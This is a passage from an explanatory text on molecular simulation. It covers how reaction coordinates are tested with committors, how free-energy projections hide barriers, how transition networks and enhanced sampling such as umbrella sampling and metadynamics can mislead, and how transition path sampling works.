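Peters and Trout tried this on the Ising model, a grid of cells that each belong to either the old phase or the new one, where neighbouring cells in different phases raise the energy. As with crystals, the usual coordinate is the number of cells in the nucleus, the growing cluster of the new phase. They asked whether the nucleus's surface area matters too. The table gives their results for a 32 × 32 × 32 grid, with the histogram test as an independent check. The last column applies Peters's correction to their figures.

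| Coordinate | Log-likelihood | Mean of the committor estimates | Their standard deviation (100 shots each) | σ after removing noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface area alone | −7400.2 | 0.540 | 0.211 | 0.206 |
| Number of cells alone | −6656.9 | 0.494 | 0.076 | 0.058 |
| Both | −6596.5 | 0.495 | 0.065 | 0.042 |

Both methods rank the coordinates in the same order. Adding surface area to the number of cells raised the log-likelihood by about 60, far above the threshold of 4.9, so the effect of surface area is real. It is small, though, because the number of cells alone already had a σ of 0.058. At a given number of cells, a nucleus with more surface was less likely to grow. On a flat grid of 32 × 32 cells the effect had the opposite sign, but the evidence was much weaker, with a gain of 5.0 against a threshold of 4.8.

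Peters and Trout estimate that the whole procedure takes about a tenth as much computation as a single histogram. However, it only finds the best of the candidates tested, and all of them may be bad. Peters and Trout therefore recommend a histogram test on the best candidate. If that candidate fails, researchers can score new variables on the saved shooting points without running more trajectories.

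### Alanine dipeptide under test

Many researchers had used the dihedral angles phi and psi as reaction coordinates for alanine dipeptide, a molecule that seemed not to need such tests. In *Reaction coordinates of biomolecular isomerization*, Bolhuis, Dellago and Chandler (2000) tested whether these angles were good enough. They used transition path sampling to collect transitions between the molecule's conformations, in vacuum and in water, and looked for the variables that described these transitions.

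Phi and psi were not enough in either setting. In vacuum, another dihedral angle played a significant part. In water, the solvent did too, and Bolhuis and colleagues concluded that its role was more specific than friction models can capture. A friction model replaces the water with a drag force and random kicks, like the noise term in Kramers' equation. If the water did nothing more, two copies of the molecule with the same shape would have the same committor regardless of how the water around them was arranged. Their result implies that the arrangement matters, but it did not show which feature of the hundreds of water molecules to measure.

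Ma and Dinner (2005), in *Automatic Method for Identifying Reaction Coordinates in Complex Systems*, used a computer to answer that question. They studied the molecule's change in water from C7eq to alpha-R, another of its metastable shapes. To get examples to fit, they first estimated committors by shooting from configurations all along the pathway. Mori, Okazaki and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis*, list the candidate variables, which included distances between pairs of atoms, bond angles and dihedral angles within the molecule. To capture the water's influence, Ma and Dinner added the surface area exposed to water, the density of water at points on a grid around the molecule, and the energies, forces and torques (twisting forces) on parts of the molecule.

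A genetic algorithm then searched for the best combination of variables. It kept a population of small sets of variables, discarded the poor ones, and produced new sets by mixing and altering the good ones. Each set's score depended on how well a neural network could predict the committors from those variables alone. According to Peters, the search covered thousands of candidate coordinates. Peters and Trout put the total at millions of trajectories, including both the training data and the tests of the coordinates the network proposed.

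The electrostatic torque that the water exerts around one of the molecule's backbone bonds captured the water's effect. Ma and Dinner reported that their set of coordinates was the first shown to be sufficient to specify the transition state of this reaction in explicit water. They explained that earlier attempts had failed because the torque is the sum of small contributions from many water molecules, some of them far away. Counting the water molecules near a particular atom, or tracking one hydrogen bond, would have captured very little of it.

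### Where a passing grade stops

A coordinate passes these tests for one transition under one set of conditions. Bolhuis and colleagues found that the same small molecule needed different variables in vacuum and in water. Ma and Dinner's torque is part of the coordinate for the transition from C7eq to alpha-R in water, but its success there is not evidence that it describes the slower transitions into and out of C7ax.

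The tests also depend on which configurations the researcher has collected. In the histogram test, the restrained simulation has to visit every important arrangement with s near s*. If an obstacle keeps it from reaching a second route across the barrier, the histogram can still show a clean peak at 1/2 from the first route alone. Likelihood maximization has the same weakness, because transition path sampling builds each new crossing from an old one. Minh and Sarupria explain that it finds a separate pathway only if a shooting point happens to fall near the region that divides the two pathways, which may be rare if a sizeable barrier lies between them.

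Even perfect sampling can miss a rare route, because configurations enter the histogram in proportion to their equilibrium probability. Suppose that one in a thousand configurations at s* belongs to a route on which q is 0.9 instead of 0.5. A histogram of 300 configurations would include none from that route about three-quarters of the time.

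## What can a free-energy surface hide even when the sampling is perfect?

A free-energy surface F(s) is computed from the total Boltzmann weight of all the configurations that share a value of s. That total doesn't show whether the molecule can get from one of those configurations to another. A longer simulation will eventually find a rare route, but it can't add this missing information to F(s).

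### How adding up erases barriers

Suppose a molecule has two states at the same value of s, with free energies of 0 and 2 kT, separated by a barrier of 15 kT in a direction that s does not measure. The weights of the two states are 1 and e^-2, or 0.135, which add up to 1.135, so the free energy at that value of s is −kT ln 1.135, or −0.13 kT. The plot has a single well, 0.13 kT deeper than it would be without the second state. It doesn't show that the molecule spends 12% of its time in the second state, or that getting there from the first takes about three microseconds if a move without a barrier takes a picosecond.

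The barrier vanishes because the configurations at its top have a weight of e^-15, about one in three million, which is negligible when added to 1.135. Barriers consist of improbable configurations, and probable ones dominate any sum, so a barrier remains visible after projection only if no probable configuration has the same value of s.

States that overlap only partly can be just as misleading. Let state A cover the range from s = 0 to 0.6 and state B the range from 0.4 to 1, with the same constant weight at every value of s they cover. A 10 kT barrier separates them in an unmeasured direction, so the molecule can cross only where the ranges overlap. F has the same constant value from 0 to 0.4, where only A contributes, and from 0.6 to 1, where only B does. Between 0.4 and 0.6 both contribute, so the weight doubles and F drops by kT ln 2, or 0.69 kT. The profile shows no barrier, only a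 shallow dip where the crossing is hard, and a reader could mistake the dip for an intermediate. A particle diffusing on this profile would move between the two ends roughly 22,000 times faster than the real molecule.

This is a hidden barrier, meaning one in a direction that the chosen variables do not measure. The histogram test would reveal it, because the committors at s = 0.5 would cluster near 0 and 1.

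*Simulations* (Frenkel, 2012) gives an extreme case. A particle moves in a rectangular box divided by an oblique wall. The wall is infinitely high but infinitely thin, so it takes up no room at any horizontal position. The free energy is therefore flat along the horizontal axis, although no path leads from the left end to the right.

### The height depends on the scale

A barrier can also change height when nothing is merged. The earlier example of the crystal nucleus, with a finite barrier along its diameter and an infinite one along its volume, follows from a general rule. If s′ is another variable that depends only on s, then

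F′(s′) = F(s) + kT ln |ds′/ds|

Stretching part of the axis spreads the same configurations over a greater length, which lowers their density and raises F. Suppose two molecules sit 0.3 nanometres apart when bound, and the barrier to separation is at 0.9 nanometres. Plotting F against the logarithm of the distance gives a barrier that is lower by kT ln 3, or 1.1 kT, than plotting it against the distance itself. Both plots are correct, but putting their barrier heights into the same exponential formula, with the same prefactor, would give rates that differ by a factor of three.

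The height of a free-energy barrier does not determine the crossing rate unless one also knows how fast the system moves along the plotted coordinate. Jungblut and Dellago point out that a suitable transformation of the coordinate can produce any profile. Frenkel uses one that removes the barrier altogether, and shows why the rate stays the same. For a flat-topped barrier of height ε and width W, the flux across it is proportional to (D/W) exp(−ε/kT), where D is the diffusion coefficient. With ε = 10 kT, his transformation narrows the barrier region by a factor of 22,000 and reduces the diffusion coefficient by the square of that factor. D/W therefore falls by a factor of 22,000, the same reduction that the exponential gave before the transformation.

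There are several ways to settle on one scale. *Derivation of the Invariant Free-Energy Landscape Based on Langevin Dynamics* (2018) looks for a preferred coordinate on which the motion takes the standard form of diffusion on a slope. *Entropy and Energy Profiles of Chemical Reactions* (2023) defines the profile as the free energy of a molecule held rigidly at each value of the coordinate, which does not depend on how the values are numbered. The 2018 paper also notes that the problem becomes unimportant in macroscopic systems, because free energies grow with volume while the correction does not. For a single protein, with barriers of a few kT, the correction can matter a good deal.

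None of these conventions separates states that the coordinate has merged. In the example with overlapping states, a researcher could stretch the axis between 0.4 and 0.6 until a 10 kT barrier appeared there, but they would already need to know about the barrier to put it in the right place, because F(s) doesn't show it.

### Counting crossings

The trajectory contains the information missing from F(s), since it records the molecule's moves as well as the places it visited. To build a transition network, which keeps both, the researcher sorts the saved configurations into many small clusters, called nodes, and counts how often the trajectory moves from each node to each other one. The number of visits to a node gives its free energy, and the number of moves between nodes gives the barriers.

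Suppose we divide each of the overlapping states into six cells along s, each 0.1 wide, and a long trajectory makes 220,000 moves between each pair of neighbouring cells in the same state. In the overlap, two cells of A lie opposite two cells of B. Each opposite pair exchanges about 10 moves, because the barrier makes crossings 22,000 times rarer than moves within a state. Separating A from B requires cutting both connections, which carry 20 moves in total. Every other cut between the states severs more moves, so this is the minimum cut. Its free energy is kT ln(220,000/20), or 9.3 kT, higher than that of a cut inside one state. This is the 10 kT barrier minus kT ln 2, because there are two places to cross.

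Sorting the same trajectory by s alone would put opposite cells of A and B into one bin. The 20 crossings would then start and end in the same bin and go uncounted.

A real network has thousands of nodes, so the minimum cut is not obvious by eye. Ford and Fulkerson proved that the smallest cut between two nodes equals the largest flow the network can carry between them, which a computer can find efficiently. Repeating the calculation for many pairs gives a disconnectivity graph, a tree in which each low-lying basin is a branch and two branches join at the height of the barrier between them. *Energy Landscape and Kinetic Analysis of Molecular Dynamics Simulations* uses such trees for proteins that have no stable fold, and merges basins in steps of 0.5 kT. *Topographical complexity of multidimensional energy landscapes* notes that the horizontal positions of the branches have no physical meaning,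 so the tree doesn't show how the basins are arranged around one another.

A cut-based profile is closer to the familiar plot. *A scaling law for random walks on networks* describes the first steps. The program computes the average time a walk on the network takes to reach the native state from each node, and sorts the nodes by that time. It then divides the network at each node in turn, with the quicker nodes on one side and the slower ones on the other. The fewer moves that cross the division, the higher the profile at that point. The committor can replace the average time. In *One-Dimensional Barrier-Preserving Free-Energy Projections of a β-sheet Miniprotein*, Krivov, Muff and colleagues (2008) found that the two choices gave similar profiles for a 20-residue peptide. Their profiles also separated states that overlap in ordinary projections, including a helical basin with about 11% of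 the population and a loosely structured one with about 33%.

Markov state models instead convert the same counts of moves out of each node into probabilities. The resulting table predicts how any starting population will spread over time, and its eigenvalues give the relaxation times, as those of the transfer operator do. Two states are a fair description if there is one slow relaxation, well separated from the rest, but not if there are several. *Simple few-state models reveal hidden complexity in protein folding* (2012) applied this kind of test to fourteen very large sets of folding simulations. It measured how well two states described each system, and it also predicted departures from two-state behaviour that experiments could detect.

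These methods still depend on the first sorting step. If one cluster includes configurations from both sides of a barrier, the network hides that barrier just as a projection does. *Protein dynamics investigated by inherent structure analysis* reduces this risk by moving each saved configuration downhill to the nearest energy minimum and using the minima as nodes. In only 30 nanoseconds of simulating a folded 10-residue hairpin, it found several valleys within the native state, separated by barriers of up to 3 kilocalories per mole, or about 5 kT.

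### A hairpin and a five-helix protein

In *Hidden complexity of free energy surfaces for peptide (protein) folding*, Krivov and Karplus (2004) applied the minimum-cut method to a 16-residue piece of protein G that many groups had used as a model of folding. The piece folds into a β-hairpin, two strands lying side by side and joined by a turn. When they projected their long folding and unfolding trajectory onto one or two variables, they got the smooth, simple surfaces that other groups had reported. The disconnectivity graph from the same trajectory had several low basins in the denatured state, which the projections had merged into one.

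The peptide's unfolded fraction nevertheless decayed exponentially, with a single time constant. Experimenters usually read such a decay as evidence for two states, but this peptide's denatured state was divided. However, Razavi and Voelz (2015) later analysed 9.4 milliseconds of simulations of hairpins in explicit water, including this peptide, and their Markov models predicted more than one time constant because of specific misfolded traps.

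Allen, Krivov and Paci (2009), in *Analysis of the Free-Energy Surface of Proteins from Reversible Folding Simulations*, give the more detailed comparison. They studied part of λ-repressor, a five-helix bundle that folds very fast and, in experiments, in a two-state manner. Their model represented each residue by one particle, with attraction only between residues that touch in the native structure. At the model's melting temperature, a 30-microsecond simulation produced more than 600 folding events. The two halves of the trajectory, analysed separately, gave the same network, and the basin populations differed by at most 10%, so poor sampling can't explain what is missing from the projections.

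The team first used two standard variables, the fraction of native contacts (Q) and the root-mean-square distance of the particles from their native positions (RMSD). Both jumped back and forth between a folded-looking and an unfolded-looking value, and the free-energy profile along each had two wells separated by a small barrier. But the barrier heights differed, and the native state was slightly more stable than the denatured one along the RMSD and slightly less stable along Q. A map with both variables as axes separated the two wells clearly and looked more trustworthy.

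The network analysis found five basins. Four are compact and differ in two small ways. The fifth helix is either docked against the rest of the protein or detached from it, and a loop around residues 42 to 47 is either loose or tight. The two basins with the helix docked are native states, about 2 Å from the reference structure, and the two with it detached are intermediates, at about 4 Å. On the map of RMSD against Q, these four basins overlap so much that they look like one well. The fifth basin is the denatured state, at about 15 Å.

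| Transition | Barrier |
|---|---|
| Denatured state to either intermediate | about 5 kT |
| Between the two native states | about 3 kT |
| Between the two intermediates | about 2.5 kT |
| Between a native state and its intermediate | about 2 kT |

Most folding follows two parallel routes, one in which the loop stays loose throughout and one in which it stays tight. The fifth helix docks last on both routes.

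Allen and colleagues tested whether these details mattered by altering the model. Strengthening the contacts that hold the fifth helix in place removed the intermediates, and adding two attractions in the loop left a single main route. Both variants folded more slowly than the original, each at its own melting temperature. So the features that RMSD and Q had hidden were part of the reason the model folds fast. Allen and colleagues do not claim that the real protein has these features, and they suspect that the model's denatured state contains too much helix.

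### When two variables are enough

The λ-repressor results also partly justify the simple plot. The model's folding time fits a single exponential reasonably well, because the compact basins exchange with one another faster than the denatured state turns into any of them. The four basins could therefore be treated as one if only the overall folding time mattered. Allen and colleagues add that, if the real protein behaves this way, a kinetic experiment would not reveal the intermediates or the parallel routes either.

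Schafer, Hoffman and colleagues (2012), in *Discrete Kinetic Models from Funneled Energy Landscape Simulations*, argue more broadly that evolution has selected proteins whose native contacts are much stronger than competing contacts, so configurations that look alike tend to have similar energies and lie close together in time. On such a landscape, geometric distance is a good guide to barriers. A global measure such as Q also lets researchers compare different proteins on one axis and extrapolate to other temperatures, whereas the network methods of the time generally predicted rates only for the conditions simulated. *Atomistic Peptide Folding Simulations Reveal Interplay of Entropy and Long-Range Interactions* reported two clear minima and one major barrier for the protein G hairpin along its number of native hydrogen bonds, and took this as evidence of cooperative folding. That result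 is compatible with the hidden basins Krivov and Karplus reported in 2004, because their projections also looked simple.

The defence works best for populations and overall rates. Schafer and colleagues divided a repeat protein into eight segments and found that one partly folded arrangement was relatively stable. Yet hardly any folding passed through it, so correct free energies were not enough to identify the route.

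Two variables suffice when all the probable configurations that share a pair of values interconvert much faster than the transition of interest occurs. In the example with overlapping states, adding the unmeasured direction as a second axis meets this condition, and the full 10 kT barrier appears. RMSD and Q do not meet it for transitions among the compact basins of λ-repressor, because both measure overall resemblance to the native structure and change little when one helix comes loose. The position of that helix and the tightness of the loop would probably distinguish those basins, but nobody would have known to choose these variables before the network analysis.

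Two-variable plots can also show more structure than the λ-repressor map. *Folding of Fourteen Small Proteins with a Residue Specific Force Field* (2014) used the same two axes, RMSD and Q, with a more detailed model. Several of its proteins were clearly two-state, but BBA had three major basins and λ-repressor had more than two. A second well on such a map is good evidence of a second state, but a single well could still contain several states.

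## What goes wrong when a simulation is pushed along the wrong coordinate?

The model of λ-repressor folded more than 600 times in one run, so counting crossings could reveal its hidden basins. An atom-by-atom simulation of a drug leaving a protein may show no crossings. Researchers then use enhanced sampling, adding an artificial energy V(s), called the bias, to push the molecule along a collective variable s. If s leaves out a slow motion, the resulting free-energy surface can look smooth but be badly wrong.

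### Umbrella sampling

Torrie and Valleau introduced umbrella sampling in 1977. The researcher divides the range of s into overlapping windows and runs a separate simulation in each one, with a spring V_i(s) = (K/2)(s − s_i)² that holds the molecule near the centre of the window, s_i. A window at the top of a barrier therefore collects as much data as one in a valley. Within a window the molecule visits each value of s with a probability p_i(s) proportional to exp(−(F(s) + V_i(s))/kT), so

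F(s) = −kT ln p_i(s) − V_i(s) + c_i

The constant c_i is unknown and differs between windows, but neighbouring windows overlap, so the researcher can shift the pieces up or down until they match. The weighted histogram analysis method does this for all the windows at once. Zhu and colleagues note that choosing the centres and spring strengths often takes trial and error.

### Metadynamics

Laio and Parrinello, in *Escaping free-energy minima* (2002), proposed a method that builds the bias during the simulation. At regular intervals the program notes the current value of s and adds a small hill of energy there, usually a Gaussian bump of height W and width σ. After many hills, centred at s₁, s₂ and so on, the bias is

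V(s) = Σ W exp(−(s − s_k)²/2σ²)

The hills pile up wherever the molecule lingers. They raise the floor of its valley until the molecule crosses the lowest pass into the next valley, which fills in the same way. Once every valley is full, the free energy F plus the summed hills V is roughly level, so F is roughly −V up to a constant. In Laio and Parrinello's example, a curve with three valleys, the first valley was full after about 20 hills, the second after about 80, and the whole curve was level after about 320.

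Laio and Parrinello's original version used several copies of the system, held at fixed values of s, to measure the average force, and then moved s in response to that force and the hills. They thought an ordinary simulation with added hills would find the exits from a valley but would not give quantitative free energies. Later theory justified this simpler version, which is now standard.

Hills of constant height have a drawback: the estimate never settles. It fluctuates around the answer for as long as the run continues, and a long run may push the molecule into shapes of no physical interest. Barducci, Bussi and Parrinello (2008), in *Well-Tempered Metadynamics*, solved this by multiplying the height of each new hill by exp(−V/kΔT), where V is the bias already present at that point and ΔT is a temperature that the researcher chooses. The hills shrink, and the bias approaches

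V(s) = −[ΔT/(T + ΔT)] F(s)

With T = 300 K and ΔT = 1200 K, the bias cancels four-fifths of the free energy, so a 15 kT barrier falls to 3 kT. Multiplying V by −5/4 recovers F. Barducci and colleagues tried three values of ΔT on alanine dipeptide in vacuum. For all three, the free-energy difference between C7eq and C7ax reached the reference value of about 2.2 kcal/mol within a few nanoseconds, far less than the roughly 0.2 microseconds the molecule ordinarily needs to leave C7ax.

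### Undoing the push

A biased simulation visits configurations in the wrong proportions. To correct any average taken from it, the researcher gives each saved configuration the weight

w = exp(V(s)/kT)

A configuration saved where the bias was 5 kT therefore counts about 148 times as much as one saved where it was zero. Gökdemir and Rydzewski (2024), in *Machine Learning of Slow Collective Variables and Enhanced Sampling via Spatial Techniques*, add that the bias in metadynamics changes during the run, so the weights also need a time-dependent offset.

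The weight depends only on s, so reweighting preserves the ratio in which the simulation sampled two configurations with the same s. If the simulation never visited one of them, reweighting cannot recover it. The bias also depends only on s, so it raises the energy of every configuration with the same s by the same amount and leaves the height of any barrier between them at that s unchanged.

### A side chain that stays behind

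Suppose researchers want the free energy of pulling a drug out of a protein. The coordinate s runs from 0, where the drug is bound, to 1, where it is free, and the true free energy difference is 10 kT. A side chain near the pocket can be closed or open, with a 15 kT barrier between them. The closed position is 4 kT lower when the drug is bound, and the open position is 4 kT lower when the drug is gone.

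| Side chain | Drug bound (kT) | Drug free (kT) | Difference (kT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays closed | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| Stays open | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| Moves freely between the two | about 0 | about 10 | 10 |

The researchers start from a crystal structure of the bound drug, so the side chain is closed. With a 15 kT barrier, the side chain flips only about once every three microseconds, and the windows are perhaps 50 nanoseconds long. Nearly every window therefore samples only the closed position, and the calculation gives 14 kT. The error is 2.4 kcal/mol, which makes the drug appear to bind 55 times too strongly. Ten repeats from the same crystal structure would agree, but all would have roughly the same error. The profile would be smooth because each window has sampled its closed configurations thoroughly.

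Starting with the drug outside and the side chain open, then pushing the drug in, would give 6 kT. This dependence on direction or starting point is called hysteresis. It is a useful warning sign, but researchers can see it only if they run the calculation both ways.

The problem looks different in metadynamics. After the hills have levelled the profile for the closed position, the bias is 14 kT higher at s = 0 than at s = 1. If the side chain then flips open, the combined energy at s = 1 becomes 8 kT lower than at s = 0. The drug stays outside until new hills make up this difference, and the estimate moves from 14 kT to 6 kT. A flip back would reverse the change. A researcher who stopped before the first flip would have reported a steady estimate of 14 kT.

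Some standard checks do not help here. *Puckering Free Energy of Pyranoses* (2010), a study of six-membered sugar rings, corrects the profile by freezing the bias at the end of a metadynamics run, continuing the simulation, and using any remaining unevenness in the visits to s. This removes errors that the hills leave behind. In the drug example, however, the visits would be even and the correction close to zero, because the side chain would still be closed. The paper warns that methods of this kind are meaningful only if the collective variables represent all the slow motions.

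A hidden barrier distorts the profile only if the free-energy difference between the hidden states changes along s. If the closed position had been 4 kT lower at both ends, sampling either position alone would have given the right answer of 10 kT.

### Drugs compared with themselves

*What to Make of Zero* (Khuttan and Gallicchio, 2023) uses a case where the true answer is known, which is rare in real calculations. It computes how much more strongly a drug binds to a protein than an identical copy of itself, so the answer is zero. The simulation contains both copies, one in the protein and one in water, and gradually changes the energy function until they have swapped places. A parameter that measures the progress of the swap serves as s.

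One of the drugs Khuttan and Gallicchio studied was rilpivirine, which binds to an enzyme of HIV. It is mostly extended or L-shaped in water but has to fold into a U to bind, and its bonds rotate slowly. Five runs gave 1.80, 1.07, 1.06, 3.75 and −3.40 kcal/mol, so the worst error was more than 6 kT. They then ran metadynamics on the bond rotations of the drug alone in water and added the resulting bias to the binding calculation. The five results then ranged from 0.03 to 1.35 kcal/mol.

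The error was harder to detect for CHEMBL3402749, a molecule that binds to the protein c-Met, than for rilpivirine, whose runs disagreed with one another. The five CHEMBL3402749 runs had an average error of 1.31 kcal/mol (2.2 kT), the largest of the 13 molecules tested this way, but they were less scattered than those of most of the other molecules. Biasing the rotations brought the average error to −0.41 kcal/mol. With 13 molecules and only five runs for each, chance may account for part of the original error, and Khuttan and Gallicchio consider the method's systematic error small overall.

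They also compared about 100 molecules with themselves, without the extra bias, and found average errors of 0.80 to 0.87 kcal/mol for the three proteins. Earlier calculations with the same method had compared different molecules for the same proteins and missed the experimental values by 0.98 to 1.50 kcal/mol. Much of the error that seemed to come from the force field may therefore have come from poor sampling.

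*Free Energy Calculations using a Swarm-Enhanced Sampling Molecular Dynamics Approach* describes a similar test on butane, in which the answer moved further from zero as the barrier to rotation inside the molecule was raised. A group of coupled copies that pushed one another over the barrier brought the answer back to zero for barriers of up to 6 kcal/mol, or 10 kT.

Large proteins show the same lag. Mhp1 carries molecules across a cell membrane by switching between an outward-facing and an inward-facing shape. *Conformational Changes in Two Inter-Helical Loops of Mhp1 Membrane Transporter* reports simulations that drove the protein from one shape to the other. Two loops resisted and changed abruptly only late in the simulations. When only the overall structure was driven, the loops did not reach their proper final shape, but when the loops were driven, much of the protein followed. The loops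 were among the slower parts of the motion, even though the overall structure was the obvious coordinate to drive.

### Wrong, or only slow?

In umbrella sampling the bias is fixed, so each window would eventually visit every configuration in the right proportion, whatever the coordinate. A bad coordinate slows the sampling and gives a wrong answer only because the run is finite. In well-tempered metadynamics the bias changes more and more slowly, so even a slow hidden motion should eventually have time to adjust to it. Barducci and colleagues derived the limiting bias without assuming that the hidden variables move faster than the biased coordinate s.

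They also tested this on a simplified model of alanine dipeptide, biasing only phi and artificially controlling how fast psi moved. The calculations reached the same result in roughly the same time across settings that spanned two orders of magnitude. This is weak reassurance, because a hundredfold slowdown corresponds to a barrier of less than 5 kT, and the side chain's barrier was 15 kT.

Hills of constant height have no such guarantee. If the hidden motion is too slow to keep up with them, the estimate keeps swinging, as it would between 14 and 6 kT in the drug example. In *On the Convergence of Metadynamics with Gaussian Hills*, Badanin and Rogacheva (2026) explicitly assume that everything except s equilibrates rapidly. They prove that well-tempered metadynamics converges for a periodic variable, such as a dihedral angle. For a variable confined to a finite interval, however, Gaussian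 hills have no smooth steady state, so the method can fail near the edges even with a perfect coordinate. A common fix is to replace the hills with constants outside a chosen interval, but their analysis suggests that this works only if the free energy there is nearly flat over distances much larger than the width of a hill.

A poor coordinate can also give a good answer quickly. The dihedral angles phi and psi leave out the water that helps determine how alanine dipeptide changes shape. Laio and Parrinello biased only these two angles in a simulation of the molecule in water and found a barrier of 2 kcal/mol out of C7eq, close to the 2.1 kcal/mol from an earlier calculation by another method. They concluded that the barriers in the neglected directions were small enough for the water to rearrange without being biased. The bias can also move s to a region where the hidden barrier is lower.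 For example, a side chain that is stuck while a drug is bound may turn freely after the drug has left.

Even a correct profile can give the wrong rate, as in the earlier example of overlapping states. *Erroneous Reduction of Energy Barriers By One-Dimensional Potentials of Mean Force* describes a nanoparticle that interacted with a membrane and moved almost a hundred times more slowly than its one-dimensional profile predicted.

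### What the remedies cost

The direct remedy is to bias the missing variable too, but Laio and Parrinello point out that the number of hills needed grows exponentially with the number of variables. If 20 hills cover one variable, two variables need 400 and three need 8,000. The researcher also has to know which variable is missing. In binding simulations, it often describes water. In *The role of water in host-guest interaction*, Rizzi, Bonati and colleagues (2020) used machine learning to construct such a variable and obtained binding free energies in good agreement with experiment.

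Biasing an extra variable can also cause problems. *Molecular simulations to investigate the impact of N6-methylation in RNA recognition* (2024) biased the number of water molecules in a protein's RNA-binding pocket to speed up their exchange. The simulations needed an energy wall to keep that number low, because several water molecules entering at once would probably have pushed the RNA out. Khuttan and Gallicchio found that biasing the rotations of etravirine, a relative of rilpivirine, doubled the variance of the results for that molecule. Etravirine already has the right shape in water, so the bias made it spend time in shapes that hardly matter for binding.

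In 2008, Zheng, Chen and Yang proposed the orthogonal space random walk, which samples the hidden direction without requiring anyone to identify it. It targets what they called hidden barriers by flattening the free energy along both s and the force that the rest of the system exerts on s. In the drug example, leaving the pocket takes 14 kT with the side chain closed and 6 kT with it open, so the average force on the drug differs between the two positions even at the same s. Pushing the simulation to explore the whole range of forces therefore encourages the side chain to flip, but the simulation has to fill two dimensions instead of one. According to *Polymorphism at 129 dictates metastable conformations of the human prion protein*, such methods can overcome only barriers in variables strongly coupled to s. A side chain that exerts nearly the same force in both positions would stay stuck.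 The free energy profile along s would still be nearly right, but the populations of the side chain's two positions would be wrong.

Replica exchange needs no collective variable at all. Several copies of the system run at once at different temperatures, and at intervals the program proposes to swap the configurations of two copies. It accepts the swap with probability

min(1, exp[(1/kT₁ − 1/kT₂)(U₁ − U₂)])

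where T₁ and T₂ are the temperatures of the two copies and U₁ and U₂ are their energies before the swap. This rule keeps the statistics at every temperature correct. The hot copies cross barriers and pass what they find down to the cold ones. An energy barrier of 15 kT at 300 K is only 10 kT at 450 K, and the molecule crosses it about 150 times faster. Heating doesn't help with a barrier that consists of entropy, where the molecule has to find one of a few narrow openings.

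Swaps succeed only if the energies of neighbouring copies overlap. The average energy grows in proportion to the number of atoms, but its fluctuations grow only as the square root, so larger systems need more closely spaced temperatures. A system with 100 times as many atoms needs about ten times as many copies. To reduce the number of copies, some researchers heat only part of the system, such as the protein without its water. Others combine tempering with a bias along s. *Combine Umbrella Sampling with Integrated Tempering Method for Efficient and Accurate Calculation* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2013) does this for surfaces with hidden barriers or several parallel channels.

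The simplest safeguard is to repeat the calculation from different starting structures. Each extra start takes as much computing time as the original calculation. In the drug example, one run from the closed position and one from the open position would give 14 and 6 kT, and the disagreement would reveal the problem. These two results wouldn't be enough to calculate the correct value, because combining them requires the free-energy difference between the two positions, which neither run measures. Researchers would also have to know that the open position exists before they could start a run from it.

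## How are reaction mechanisms found that nobody had guessed?

Transition path sampling needs only the two end states, A and B, unlike enhanced sampling along a chosen coordinate. It collects many natural crossings from A to B, and the researcher then looks for the mechanism in them. Christoph Dellago, Peter Bolhuis, David Chandler and colleagues introduced it in 1998. *Bridging the Time Scale Gap with Transition Path Sampling* (Dellago and Chandler, 2002) describes it as a way to overcome both the long waits for a transition and the lack of prior knowledge about how it happens.

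The method saves time because crossings are short even when the waits between them are long. *Artificial Intelligence Resolves Kinetic Pathways of Magnesium Binding to RNA* (2022) studied how a magnesium ion exchanges a water molecule for an oxygen atom of the RNA. The exchange typically takes less than half a picosecond, while the states before and after it last for milliseconds. An ordinary simulation would run about two billion steps of waiting for every step of crossing.

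### Monte Carlo on whole trajectories

A Monte Carlo method proposes random changes to a sample and accepts or rejects each one by a rule that makes every possible sample turn up as often as it should. In most molecular simulations of this kind the sample is a single configuration. In transition path sampling it is an entire trajectory. Researchers call the basic step a shooting move:

1. Take a trajectory that leaves A and reaches B.
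2. Pick one of its saved moments at random. This is the shooting point.
3. Keep the atoms where they are and change their velocities slightly.
4. Run the simulation forward and backward in time until each run enters A or B.
5. If one run ends in A and the other in B, join them into a new path and take it as the next sample, subject to a rule about length. Otherwise keep the old path and count it again.

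The first path can be unrealistic, such as one from a very hot or biased simulation, because later moves replace every part of it and researchers discard the early samples.

According to *Precision shooting* (2008), small disturbances grow exponentially, and trajectories typically separate within a few picoseconds. Even a tiny velocity change therefore gives a different path, which often still crosses. A larger change explores faster but fails more often. Dellago, Bolhuis and Chandler (1999) analysed this trade-off and found that sampling was most efficient when about 40% of the moves succeeded.

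### Why the paths come out in the right proportions

The probability of a path is the probability of its first configuration multiplied by the probability of each step that follows. Write ρ(x) for the equilibrium probability of x and p(x→y) for the chance of a step from x to y. At equilibrium every step is as frequent as its reverse, so ρ(x)p(x→y) = ρ(y)p(y→x). This lets us start the product at any point on the path, such as the shooting point x_s:

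W = ρ(x_s) × (probability of the steps forward from x_s) × (probability of the steps backward from x_s)

The simulation produces the forward and backward steps with exactly these probabilities. The remaining factor, ρ(x_s), is the same for the old and new paths because both go through x_s. (If the new velocities change the energy, the rule needs an extra Boltzmann factor. Many researchers avoid this by drawing completely new velocities from the thermal distribution.) The only other difference is that a path with L saved points offers L places to shoot from. A new path that joins A to B should therefore be accepted with probability

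min(1, L_old / L_new)

We can check this with the walker on five squares. Half of all crossings from A to B take the shortest path, which visits squares 1, 2 and 3. Another eighth step back once and visit 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3. The sampler should therefore produce the short path four times as often as the longer one. If it accepted every path that joined A to B, it would produce the short path only 2.4 times as often, because a shot from any of five points can produce the longer path but only three points can produce the short one. Accepting the change from short to long three times in five restores the ratio of four to one.

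This rule uses no reaction coordinate, and no artificial force acts on the molecule. The program does need a collective variable, but only to recognise A and B and tell them apart. If the definition of B included part of A's valley, the program would accept paths that never crossed the barrier. Dellago and colleagues compared the method with ordinary simulation on a model system whose barriers were low enough for both, and found excellent agreement.

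The guarantee depends on using the right acceptance rule. Some variants choose each shooting point from the previous one, and *Revisiting Shooting Point Monte Carlo Methods for Transition Path Sampling* (2024) corrected the original rules for two of them, aimless shooting and spring shooting, when path lengths vary. Shooting mostly from near the top of the barrier also saves time, because more moves succeed there. *Correlation-Free Transition Path Sampling through Shooting Point Generation Guided by Committor Learning* (2026) notes that choosing points unevenly usually requires knowing a suitable reaction coordinate, so its method learns the committor to guide the choice. A bad coordinate does much less harm here than in umbrella sampling or metadynamics, because it wastes moves but leaves the statistics correct, as long as the acceptance rule accounts for how the points are chosen.

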